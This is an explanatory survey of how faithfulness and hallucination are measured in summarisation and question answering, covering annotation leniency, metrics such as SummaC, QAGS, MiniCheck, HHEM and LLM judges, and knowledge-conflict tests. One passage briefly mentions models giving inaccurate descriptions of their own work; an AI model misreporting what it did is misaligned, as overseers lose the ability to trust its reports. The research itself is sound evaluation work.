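Annotators often give one label to a whole summary. Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful, so the summary's label should equal the lowest label among its sentences. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that annotators are more lenient and pass a summary if most of it is right. They describe human labels as not "locally faithful", meaning that the label on the whole doesn't match what the strict rule would give from its parts.

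To test this, they had five open language models label each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). For a summary whose three sentences get 1, 1 and 0, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. They calculated whether the minimum or the mean correlates better with the human label across four collections. If people apply the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, the minimum should correlate better.

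They also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. A human reviewer checked a sample of the flagged sentences.

| Collection | Models for which the mean beat the minimum | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
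| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Where the mean had the higher correlation, its lead was at most 0.14, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a small difference can hide a large bias. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

The two collections with the clearest results are also the least suitable for the test. HaluEval labels existing reference summaries as faithful and altered versions as hallucinated, so its labels don't record anyone's overall impression. In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences sampled for checking were fragments or too unclear to judge. For two of the five models, the label of the best sentence predicted the human label there better than the mean did, even though one faithful sentence doesn't make a summary faithful. Even in AggreFact-CNN, only 399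 of the 1,017 labels come from people who scored the summary as a whole, and the rest come from annotators who marked individual errors.

A follow-up by Zhang and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They took about 10,000 sentences from two other collections, all labelled directly by people, and split each into smaller claims. The mean across a sentence's claims beat the minimum in all ten comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16. Among sentences that people had passed, all five models flagged a claim in 13.9% in one collection and 9.8% in the other. A reviewer confirmed errors in 4 of 10 flagged sentences from the first and 5 of 10 from the second. That suggests about one in twenty of the sentences people had passed contains an error, though twenty is a very small sample.

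Some of the confirmed errors are simple slips, such as a council resolution numbered 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Others involve inference. According to one summary, a resolution passed unanimously, but the source has only "the ayes have it", which means the yes votes won.

So human labels do hide local errors. It is less clear that averaging is the cause, because annotators who overlook errors would produce much the same pattern. Suppose every summary has three sentences, each with a 20% chance of being unfaithful, and an annotator applies the strict rule but notices only half of the bad sentences. A summary with three bad sentences will usually fail, while a summary with one will pass half the time. The annotator's verdicts will correlate slightly better with the mean of the sentence labels (0.63) than with the minimum (0.62), even if those labels are perfect. The mathematical argument in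 *Averaging Bias* compares the averaging annotator only with one who never misses anything, so it doesn't distinguish leniency from oversight. Clearer instructions might correct leniency but wouldn't help an annotator who hasn't seen the error.

High agreement among annotators can mean that they all missed the same error. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label every sentence in 96 summaries of short stories. Their agreement was high, at 0.85 on Fleiss' kappa, but labelling the same summaries in two other ways revealed errors that the annotators had missed and that were obvious once pointed out. In one story, a stray terrier hears a girl say "I'll see you tomorrow" and takes the last word for his name. The summary introduces "a small terrier named Tomorrow", and only the researchers' own review caught the mistake.

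### What annotation projects can do about it

Stricter guidelines make labels easier to compare, because two annotators who follow the same rule about outside knowledge should treat "Joe Biden" the same way. But guidelines can't cover every case, and they often still require judgement. For example, Koupaee and colleagues define a category only for deductions that make a sentence "noticeably harder" to check, so annotators have to decide which deductions do. The choice of annotators can matter more than the wording. When Subbiah and colleagues put the same question to different groups, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries, freelancers on Upwork passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45%.

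Extra categories show how much of an error rate depends on disputed cases, as with GPT-5's rates of 6% and 22%. They also lower agreement, because judges can disagree about each new boundary, and someone still has to decide which categories count as errors. A clearer scheme separates whether the source supports a claim from whether the claim is true, as *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) does in its definitions. "Benign" and "Out-Dependent" both partly merge the two questions.

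Some projects go further and remove the ambiguous cases. When Seo and colleagues did this, the ranking of the detectors and models they tested changed. Koupaee and colleagues found that automatic verdicts matched human labels better without these cases. Agreement should rise when the items people find hardest to judge are discarded, and the rise doesn't mean the remaining labels are more accurate. Removing these cases also leaves few inferences in the test, although newer models seem to make more of them.

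Requiring annotators to cite evidence is the best way to keep them from overlooking errors. An annotator who has to cite the sentence behind "unanimous support" will find "the ayes have it" and probably notice the difference. This works less well when the output adds something the source never mentions, because there is no passage to cite. Evidence can also persuade people of things that aren't true. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two people reviewed disputed labels in two older collections of news summaries. Where two language models agreed against the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. But the reviewers had read the models' reasons first, and the original labels came without any. In *STORYSUMM*, annotators who saw a list of possible errors written by GPT-4 accepted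 at least one that wasn't an error.

The remaining option is to keep every annotator's answer instead of forcing a verdict. Atasoy and colleagues cite the computational linguist Barbara Plank, who argued in 2022 that researchers should model this variation, not suppress it. For the Peyton dialogue, knowing that 60% of readers would accept "daughter" is more informative than either label. But estimating such a percentage reliably takes many annotators. A panel of three will split 48% of the time on a claim that 80% of all readers would accept, and 75% of the time on a claim that only half would accept, so one split is weak evidence of which kind of claim the panel judged. This approach also gives a careless answer the same weight as a thoughtful minority reading.

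For inferred claims, recording the derivation would be more useful than collecting more verdicts. The annotator would list the source sentences used, any outside fact needed, and any step that is only likely. For the green jacket, that means one line about what Masters winners receive. A golf magazine could then accept the claim and a general encyclopedia could reject it, without anyone labelling the data again. The web pages that Ding and colleagues required are a step in this direction. The main obstacle is time. The annotators in *Verifying the Verifiers* needed about four minutes per claim just to check reasoning that a model had already written out, though the claims were difficult. At that pace, one person would need about 136 hours for the 2,044 sentences in the Gray Zone study.

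## How faithfulness is scored in summarisation

Checking a claim by hand takes minutes, so researchers who compare many models on thousands of summaries use programs. These programs differ mainly in how much of the source they compare with a claim at one time, and this limits which derivations they can recognise.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE, the best-known of the older scores, compares a model's summary with one that a person wrote:

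ROUGE-N = matching sequences of N words ÷ all sequences of N words in the human summary

Suppose a person summarises the drug trial as "Recovery was more common on the placebo than on the drug". A model that writes "Recovery was more common on the drug than on the placebo" gets the result backwards but uses the same words, so its ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1. Its ROUGE-2 is 0.9, because nine of the ten pairs of adjacent words match. "Patients given the dummy pill got better more often" is faithful, but it shares only "the" and "more" with the human summary, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.18.

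ROUGE also ignores the source. If the human summary contains unsupported material, as most XSum summaries do, a model scores higher for reproducing it. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) cites several studies in which word-overlap scores correlated poorly with human judgements of factuality. The scores remain popular because they are easy to compute.

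BERTScore compares vectors that represent the words' meanings instead of looking for exact matches, so "dummy pill" can match "placebo". But "drug" and "placebo" are also close in meaning, and Malin and colleagues warn that two sentences on the same subject can get a high score while stating different facts.

Another simple method looks for names in the summary that don't occur in the source. It would flag "England" in a summary of the trial but miss "All 240 people were in Leeds". More elaborate programs extract facts from both texts as triples, such as (150 people, received, the drug), and compare the two sets. These programs have trouble with anything the source only implies.

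### Comparing sentence pairs

An entailment model takes two texts and outputs a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. These models are trained mostly on single sentences, and early attempts to run them on whole articles failed. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model output a 0.91 probability that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence.

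SummaC, their method, therefore works on pairs of sentences:

1. Split the source into M sentences and the summary into N.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair. Call the entailment probability for source sentence i and summary sentence j E_ij.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability it gets from any source sentence.
4. Average these N numbers.

score = (1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij

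In the same example, the best scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scored 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence it would have scored 0.985.

The drug trial report shows the weakness of this method. Its first sentence gives the total (240) and the two cities, the second gives the size of the drug group (150) and assigns the rest to the placebo, and the third gives the recoveries. The table is for a hypothetical entailment model that makes no mistakes and has the background information that Leeds and Hull are in England. Dividing the report into blocks of two sentences puts sentences 1 and 2 together and leaves sentence 3 by itself.

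| Claim | Source sentences needed | One sentence at a time | Blocks of two | Whole report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 people got the drug | 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 90 people got the placebo | 1 and 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Recovery was commoner on the placebo | 1, 2 and 3 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The trial was in England | 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| All 240 people were in Leeds | None | Fail | Fail | Fail |
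| The drug slowed recovery | None | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Score | | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

No single sentence supports "90 people got the placebo", because the subtraction uses one number from the first sentence and one from the second. A summary with only the four derivable claims would be entirely faithful but score only 0.5.

Laban and colleagues recognised that a summary sentence may combine several source sentences, so they tested blocks of two source sentences. Accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Perhaps few summaries in their collections required combining sentences. Fixed blocks also separate some adjacent sentences, such as the second and third in the trial report.

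Those percentages are for a second version of SummaC. It replaces the maximum in step 3 by sorting all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and using a small trained layer to turn the counts into one number. This makes it less sensitive to one stray high score, but each score still comes from a single pair.

The SummaC paper compares methods for detecting unfaithful summaries by their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries they pass and the share of unfaithful ones they fail. Guessing gets 50%, even in a collection where nearly every summary is faithful. Across six collections of news summaries, the simple version of the SummaC method reached 72.1%, and checking for names that don't appear in the source text reached 56.8%.

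Pairing sentences partly compensated for weak entailment models. When Laban and colleagues used a model that had also been trained on a fact-checking dataset, comparing each summary sentence with the whole article worked slightly better than the simple sentence-pair method (73.1% against 72.1%). *Faithful by Design* (2026) describes a whole-document comparison for 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. A small entailment model compares each summary sentence with the full trial record, and the score is the share of sentences whose entailment probability exceeds 0.5.

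### Asking the same questions of both texts

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a method called QAGS. If a summary is faithful, a question about it should get the same answer from the summary as from the source. One model picks out names and key phrases in the summary and writes a question that each would answer. A second model answers every question twice, once from each text. With K questions,

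QAGS = (1/K) Σ_k similarity(answer from source, answer from summary)

For "All 240 people were in Leeds", the question might be "Where were the 240 people?" The summary gives "Leeds" and the report gives "Leeds and Hull". F1, a common measure of word overlap between answers, is 0.5 for this pair, so the claim gets half credit even though it contradicts the report. The mismatched answers still show where the mistake is. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) counts this as an advantage over entailment scores and heavy computation as the method's main drawback.

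The answering model has the whole source, so in principle it can combine sentences. However, Malin and colleagues note that these methods suit answers that the text states directly. Older answering models usually copied a phrase from the text, and "90" isn't in the trial report. A current language model could do the subtraction. The method can also fail if either model makes a mistake.

*QuestEval* (2021) adds a second set of questions, written from the source, to find out what the summary leaves out. As *QFS-Composer* (2026) explains, a further component gives each question a weight according to how important it is. Let w(q) be the weight of question q and a(q) the probability that the summary contains an answer to it. Then

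recall = Σ_q w(q) · a(q) ÷ Σ_q w(q)

The final score combines this recall with the agreement between answers. In its developers' tests, QuestEval matched human judgements much better than earlier scores did. In the comparison by Laban and colleagues, it scored 69.4%, five points below the better version of SummaC. It processed 23 documents a minute, while SummaC processed 433.

### Splitting the summary into claims

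Several methods use a language model to split the summary into claims, then check each claim against the source. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example of why this might help. According to one summary of a broadcast discussion, some airlines say they can't control things like the weather and labour problems, but experts disagree. This sentence contains four claims: the airlines' view of weather, their view of labour, and the experts' disagreement with each. In the discussion, an expert accepts that airlines can't control the weather and disputes only labour. The claim that experts disagree about the weather is therefore unsupported, and a checker that judges the sentence as a whole could easily miss it.

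These methods split only the output into claims, so whether they can combine information from several source sentences depends on the model that checks the claims. Splitting also increases the number of checks. By one count, a machine-written biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, so checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls to the checking model.

Splitting claims has improved accuracy only slightly. When Tang and colleagues tried this on ten test collections, GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while that of their own best detector fell by 1.4 points.

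### Detectors trained for the task

AlignScore, from 2023, is a small language model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and fact verification. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how it handles long texts. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the sentence's highest score, and averages these scores across the summary. SummaC uses the same procedure with smaller blocks. The trial report fits in one chunk, so AlignScore could in principle confirm that 90 people got the placebo. In a long article, the two numbers needed for that inference might be in different chunks.

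Tang and colleagues trained the detector **MiniCheck** specifically to combine information from different sentences. They took claims written by people and used GPT-3.5 to split each into facts. For every fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when taken together. For "90 people got the placebo", the pair could be the first two sentences of the trial report. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the pairs. Leaving out one sentence of a pair produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim.

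MiniCheck's best model, trained on 14,000 examples made in this and a related way plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, reached 74.7% on the ten collections, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Running the full test cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. MiniCheck assumes a single document is enough to support each claim. It would miss the claim about the company that bought two startups, because the evidence is spread over three texts, unless someone first joined them.

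**HHEM**, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, comes from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software. It takes a source and an output and returns a score from 0 to 1. An output counts as faithful if it scores above 0.5, and as a hallucination otherwise. The first version, documented on the page for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, was an entailment model further trained on pairs of texts labelled for factual consistency.

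In one of Vectara's sample pairs, the source has a boy on a red bridge and the output puts him on a blue one, which scores close to 0. In another, the source "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" is paired with "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub", which scores 0.61 and passes the cutoff. The second output is plausible but doesn't strictly follow from the source, because the man may not drink what he buys, and it may not be alcoholic. The cutoff therefore also affects how much plausible inference counts as support.

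The first HHEM could take only 512 tokens, source and output together. When Jing and colleagues used it on longer travel documents, they cut the source into overlapping windows, compared the whole output with each window, and kept the highest score. A faithful summary that draws on both the beginning and the end of a document can score low under this method, because there may be no single window that supports all of it.

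Later versions accept longer inputs, but the free one, HHEM-2.1-Open, often misses errors. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares it with the commercial HHEM-2.3 on news summaries from RAGTruth. The free version caught at most 38% of the unfaithful summaries, however long the article, while the commercial version caught at least 76%. The free version's median score for these unfaithful summaries was at least 0.64, high enough to pass. Vectara has an interest in making its paid product look better, but anyone who measures hallucination rates with the free model may be counting fewer than half of the unfaithful summaries.

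*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation along with its verdict. To create training data, the researchers had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each document and claim in a public training set. They discarded an example if its verdict differed from the existing label, if its explanation didn't make the model they were training more likely to predict the correct label, or if it didn't help with a varied set of other cases. Filtering reduced the data from about 52,000 examples to 28,000.

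They used these to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. FaithLens received one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led an untrained copy of Llama to the correct verdict. An explanation could get the second reward just by stating the verdict, so the reward doesn't guarantee that the explanation traces the claim back to the source. Still, people who compared 120 of the explanations with GPT-4o's found them more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%.

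### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. The researcher puts the source, the output and instructions in a prompt and asks for a verdict. Jing and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 and had the judge check whether every fact traces back to the source, whether the adjectives match, whether the output adds outside knowledge, and whether the tone fits.

GPT-4 did best among the models tested. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, gave full marks to a summary saying that no changes were made to a reservation, and also to an altered version saying that several changes were made. Llama 3.1 8B made the opposite mistake and gave the lowest mark to a faithful property description because the description left out details such as the stove.

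*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaithJudge, which gives the judge worked examples. For each summary being assessed, the prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, the errors people marked in them and the relevant source passages. This helps because models often make errors on the same passage, and the annotations show how a person read it. FaithJudge only works on articles that people have already annotated, so it can compare models on a fixed set of articles but can't check summaries of new ones.

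| Method | What it compares with the output | Can it combine source sentences? |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | A human summary | No |
| SummaC | One source sentence at a time | No |
| AlignScore | One chunk of about 350 tokens at a time | Within a chunk |
| QAGS, QuestEval | The whole source | Only if the answering model can work out answers the text doesn't state |
| MiniCheck | One document at a time | Yes, within a document |
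| HHEM | The whole source, up to a length limit | In principle |
| FaithLens, LLM judges | The whole source | Yes |

Faithfulness scorers that can combine sentences don't always do it well. The best evidence comes from HoVer, a test collection of claims that take several steps to verify. FaithLens scored 82.9 out of 100 on it, MiniCheck 74.9 and AlignScore 73.3.

### How closely the scores match human labels

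Tamber and colleagues tested many methods on the same four collections. AggreFact contains summaries by older systems, and the other three contain summaries by language models. The table shows each method's balanced accuracy at judging whole summaries. GPT-4o and o3-mini received the same prompt, without examples, except in the last row.

| Method | AggreFact | RAGTruth (news) | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
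|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge (o3-mini) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 84.0% |

On FaithBench, FaithJudge beat HHEM by 31 points. Part of that gap arises because FaithBench's articles were chosen based on disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. HHEM's score rose to 66.7% when a language model first split the summaries into claims, which narrows the gap to 17 points. FaithJudge beat the same o3-mini model without annotated examples by 15 points, which is a fairer measure of what those examples add.

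In the easy cases, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that people had labelled clearly unfaithful and passed 176 of the 203 they had labelled consistent. It also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries labelled "benign", where common knowledge supports the added material, so it didn't learn a firm rule about outside knowledge from the examples. It ranked the ten models more accurately than HHEM did. Compared with the human annotations, FaithJudge reversed the order of 6 of the 45 pairs of models, and HHEM reversed 16.

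FaithLens uses a broader test of 12 tasks, covering summaries, answers from retrieved documents and fact-checking. The scores are macro-F1, as in the VeriTrail table, and the costs are for 1,200 claims.

| Model | Average of 12 tasks | CNN/DM summaries | HoVer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 82.9 | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 84.4 | 86.8 | 80.0 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 74.1 | 82.6 | $11.40 |
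| o3 | 82.1 | 67.8 | 81.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 80.7 | 70.0 | 74.9 | Not given |

FaithLens beat GPT-4.1 on eight tasks and lost on four. Against o3, it won ten and tied two. Much of its lead over both comes from news summaries, and all three score nearly the same on HoVer. Si and colleagues used labels that Seo and colleagues had corrected, with ambiguous claims removed, so the test barely measures performance on disputed inferences. GPT-4.1 and o3 also date from 2025 and are well behind current models.

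*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tests newer judges on a task whose outputs are easier to check than summaries: turning short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. The researchers rated outputs from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and compared their ratings with the judges' using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large differences as worse than small ones. On 108 outputs that they had not used to refine the prompt, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.755, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.739 to 0.750 depending on how long it reasoned, and Kimi K3 0.711. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.350, even though the researchers had used it to refine the prompt. Even Claude Opus 5 gave exactly the human rating only 70% of the time.

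Newer models don't necessarily agree more with human raters. *EJAI* (2026), a project on the environmental effects of data centres, had two people label each of 185 claims in its system's answers. GPT-4o agreed with 90.0% of their labels, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (88.6% of claims). The newer GPT-6 Astra agreed with 85.1% of the labels.

But the raters marked only 9.5% of claims as unsupported, so a judge that passed every claim would have agreed with 90.5% of their labels and beaten both models. The raters' agreement with each other is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 28 claims that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only 7. GPT-6 Astra flagged 25 claims, while GPT-4o flagged 7. Astra's extra flags could be false alarms or errors that the raters missed, and agreement figures can't distinguish the two.

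*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) contains an extreme case from a different task, in which a judge checked whether models accurately described their own work. The judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses, but it had marked every response as faithful and so missed all three inaccurate ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

Balanced accuracy doesn't correct for lenient labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that if annotators pass summaries that are mostly right, a metric can rank first because it averages as the annotators do, rather than because it checks more strictly. SummaC averages sentence scores. Its example summary scored 0.67 with one of three sentences unsupported, which would pass a cutoff of 0.5, although the usual definition makes the whole summary unfaithful.

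### Objections to automatic scoring

A common complaint is that these scores reward copying. Tamber and colleagues concede that a system could avoid hallucinations by repeating the article, but reply that usefulness is a separate question and that models asked for a concise summary still make errors. That defence is fair if all the models rephrase to a similar degree. It is weaker when one model mostly quotes and another condenses, because condensing makes a better summary but risks more errors.

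Sentence-pair scores add to the problem by favouring copied text. With a perfect entailment model, SummaC would give a word-for-word copy of the trial report 1.0 and the four derivable claims 0.5. Methods that compare a claim with the whole source don't have this particular bias. For any method, it would help to publish the hallucination rate together with the length of the summaries and the share of their text that is copied.

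Splitting a summary into claims can also remove context the claims need. "They rejected it" means little without the sentence before it. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims so that each made sense on its own, which changed between 11% and 57% of them depending on the dataset. GPT-4's accuracy as a checker stayed the same, and MiniCheck's fell by 0.6 points. Si and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and found almost no effect. Tang and colleagues suggest that models guess the missing context well, which is plausible when the source is short and about one subject.

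However, those tests don't cover errors in how claims relate to each other, such as the wrong order of steps in the Ebola example. Checking the original sentence as well as its parts would guard against these errors, but it would take one more call per sentence.

A harder problem is that the judge may misread the source in the same way as the writer. Some models took "null" in restaurant data to mean "no", and a judge with the same habit would approve their mistakes. High average agreement with people doesn't rule this out. Kochelka and colleagues found that Kimi K3 rated outputs 0.35 points higher than people did when the input facts were true, but only 0.16 points higher when they were false. The judge's ratings seem to depend partly on its beliefs about the world, which should have no bearing on faithfulness. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the effect of false inputs on faithfulness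 looked three to four times as large, which would have led them to a wrong conclusion about the writers.

The usual remedy is to use several judges from different companies. This helps against favouritism, though Tamber and colleagues saw little of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini above itself, while o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini first. Using several judges works less well when models independently misread a text in the same way. On FaithBench, a vote among four models scored 80.2%, while o3-mini alone scored 84.0%. Trained detectors can inherit the same weakness from the model that produces their training data, as GPT-4 both wrote and checked MiniCheck's training documents. FaithJudge's human annotations are a better remedy because they add a reading that doesn't come from a model.

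Finally, a score based on support doesn't measure what a summary leaves out, so the half-truth "Thirty people on the drug recovered within a week" passes. QuestEval's recall would be lower for this summary, because it doesn't answer "How many people on the placebo recovered?" But it is hard to decide which questions matter, since every summary omits most of its source. Laban and colleagues switched off QuestEval's weighting of questions because it made the score worse at finding inconsistent summaries. They were testing for support, though, so the weighting might still be good at finding important omissions.

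Some researchers, such as Kochelka and colleagues, include omissions in the faithfulness score. This suits a task where the output has to contain every fact in the input. For summaries, separate scores for faithfulness and omissions are more useful, because an editor can't tell from a single low score whether to delete a sentence or add one.

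## How faithfulness is tested in question answering

Answers to questions are easier to score than summaries because a program can compare a short answer with an answer key. But a correct answer doesn't show that the model got it from the source. If a passage names Germany as the country the United States fought in the First World War, a model will probably answer "Germany" when asked, but it would probably have given the same answer without the passage.

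An answer that follows from the passage is faithful whether the model read it there or remembered it. But testing only with accurate passages about familiar facts can't show how the model will handle a document that contradicts what it learned. Experimenters therefore change the passage so that its answer differs from the one the model remembers.

### Swapping the answer in the passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a program to change the answers in passages. Each answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and the program replaced it throughout the passage with another of the same type. For example, if a passage says that the United States declared war on Germany, "Germany" might be replaced with "Taiwan". When asked which country the United States declared war on, a faithful model answers "Taiwan",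 while a model that relies on memory answers "Germany".

They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and scored answers by exact match, which ignores little more than capitals, punctuation and articles. If p_o is the share of altered passages for which the model still gives the original answer, and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute, then

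memorisation ratio = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s)

A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. The ratio leaves out the last 30%, although most of those answers are unfaithful too. For example, "El Pollo Loco" means "the crazy chicken", but one altered passage said it means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". The last 30% also includes some remembered answers that fail exact match, such as "the astros" when the answer key has "the Houston Astros".

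The main system they tested was built on T5, a language model from 2019, and trained on either Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, or NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute in more than half of cases, and returned to the original answer in up to 20%. The version trained on NewsQA returned to the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Larger models relied more on memory. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

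Much of this was memory of the training questions. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% for questions from the training set but only 1.5% for questions whose answers had never appeared in it. But a low ratio is hard to interpret because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, it can't distinguish a model that ignores its memory from one that never learned the original answer. The filter that Longpre and colleagues used doesn't help, since a model can answer the original question just by reading the passage. Later experiments first ask the question without a passage to determine whether the model can answer it from memory.

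Training also affected the results. A model that often sees passages without the answer during training learns to ignore the passage. Longpre and colleagues found that models relied more on memory when their training passages were less relevant, and that adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a system trained to read many passages at once had a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on a trivia dataset.

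### Sources that lack the answer, disagree or are wrong

Real sources can have faults other than naming the wrong country. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is a test of about 4,900 problems built around three such faults.

| Task | Problems | Source | Question | Faithful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | Gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and used transit in 2015 | Which group was larger in 2009? | "Unknown" |
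| Inconsistent | 1,500 | One document calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker, and another calls it William Shakespeare | What is the tiger's name? | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | Describes wood as magnetic | Which statement best explains why a tree branch floats on water? | "Wood is magnetic" |

GPT-4o rewrote passages from ten existing question-answering datasets, removing the answer for the unanswerable task and adding support for a different answer for the inconsistent task. A second model checked the results, then three people judged each problem and the majority decided. For the counterfactual task, GPT-4o wrote passages supporting wrong answers to multiple-choice school science questions.

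The prompt included instructions to use only the information in the passage, and to reply "unknown" if the passage had no answer (in the unanswerable task) or "conflict" if it had several (in the inconsistent task). The table gives the share of correct replies for some of the 18 models, all released by September 2024.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
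| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary reading scores don't predict these results. Phi-3 Medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly from the original passages, close to the best model's 80.1%, but almost never reported that an answer was missing. The altered documents in the inconsistent task weren't hard to read. Command R answered 88% of questions correctly from the altered document alone and 81% from the original alone, but detected the conflict only 44% of the time when given both.

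On the counterfactual task, GPT-4o only 47.5% of the time chose the option that the passage supported. It had answered 96.3% of the original science questions correctly without a passage, so it had already learned the facts that the passages contradicted. People who read a sample of the passages chose the supported option 95% of the time.

The scoring has weak points. The figures in the table require the exact word "unknown" or "conflict". Ming and colleagues also report a looser score for the unanswerable task that accepts any reply containing "not", so "carpooling, not transit" would count as declining to answer. Using the looser score hardly changes the results for GPT-4o and Claude, but raises Phi-3 Medium's from 7.4% to 25.3%.

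In the counterfactual task, only 68.9% of the passages contain the exact wording of the supported option. The others may imply it, but some may not support it clearly. In the magnetic wood example, a passage that says wood is magnetic without connecting magnetism to floating wouldn't answer the question. Ming and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the passages with the exact wording and still found a large drop for most models, so unclear passages probably explain only a small part of the drop.

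### Altered sources and newer models

Newer models usually follow a single source that contradicts their memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested this by giving models one sentence with a wrong answer to a question such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

Models followed the sentence less often when they had already answered from memory and the user then introduced it as a new source that disagreed. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models in the study kept their original answers more often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer in 84.6% of cases for the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% for the most popular. This matters for chatbots because people often ask a question first and paste in a document when they doubt the answer.

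The instructions mattered even more. When the prompt told models to use their own knowledge, they still answered from the sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A low figure is good here because the user asked for what the model knows.

A single sentence about a film is an easier test than several paragraphs that deny basic science, so the gap between these results and GPT-4o's 47.5% doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone away. The subject matters too. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* tested this with 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one version and conflicted with it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised about 99% of the agreeing documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones, even though it followed 99.1% of the sentences about films and similar facts.

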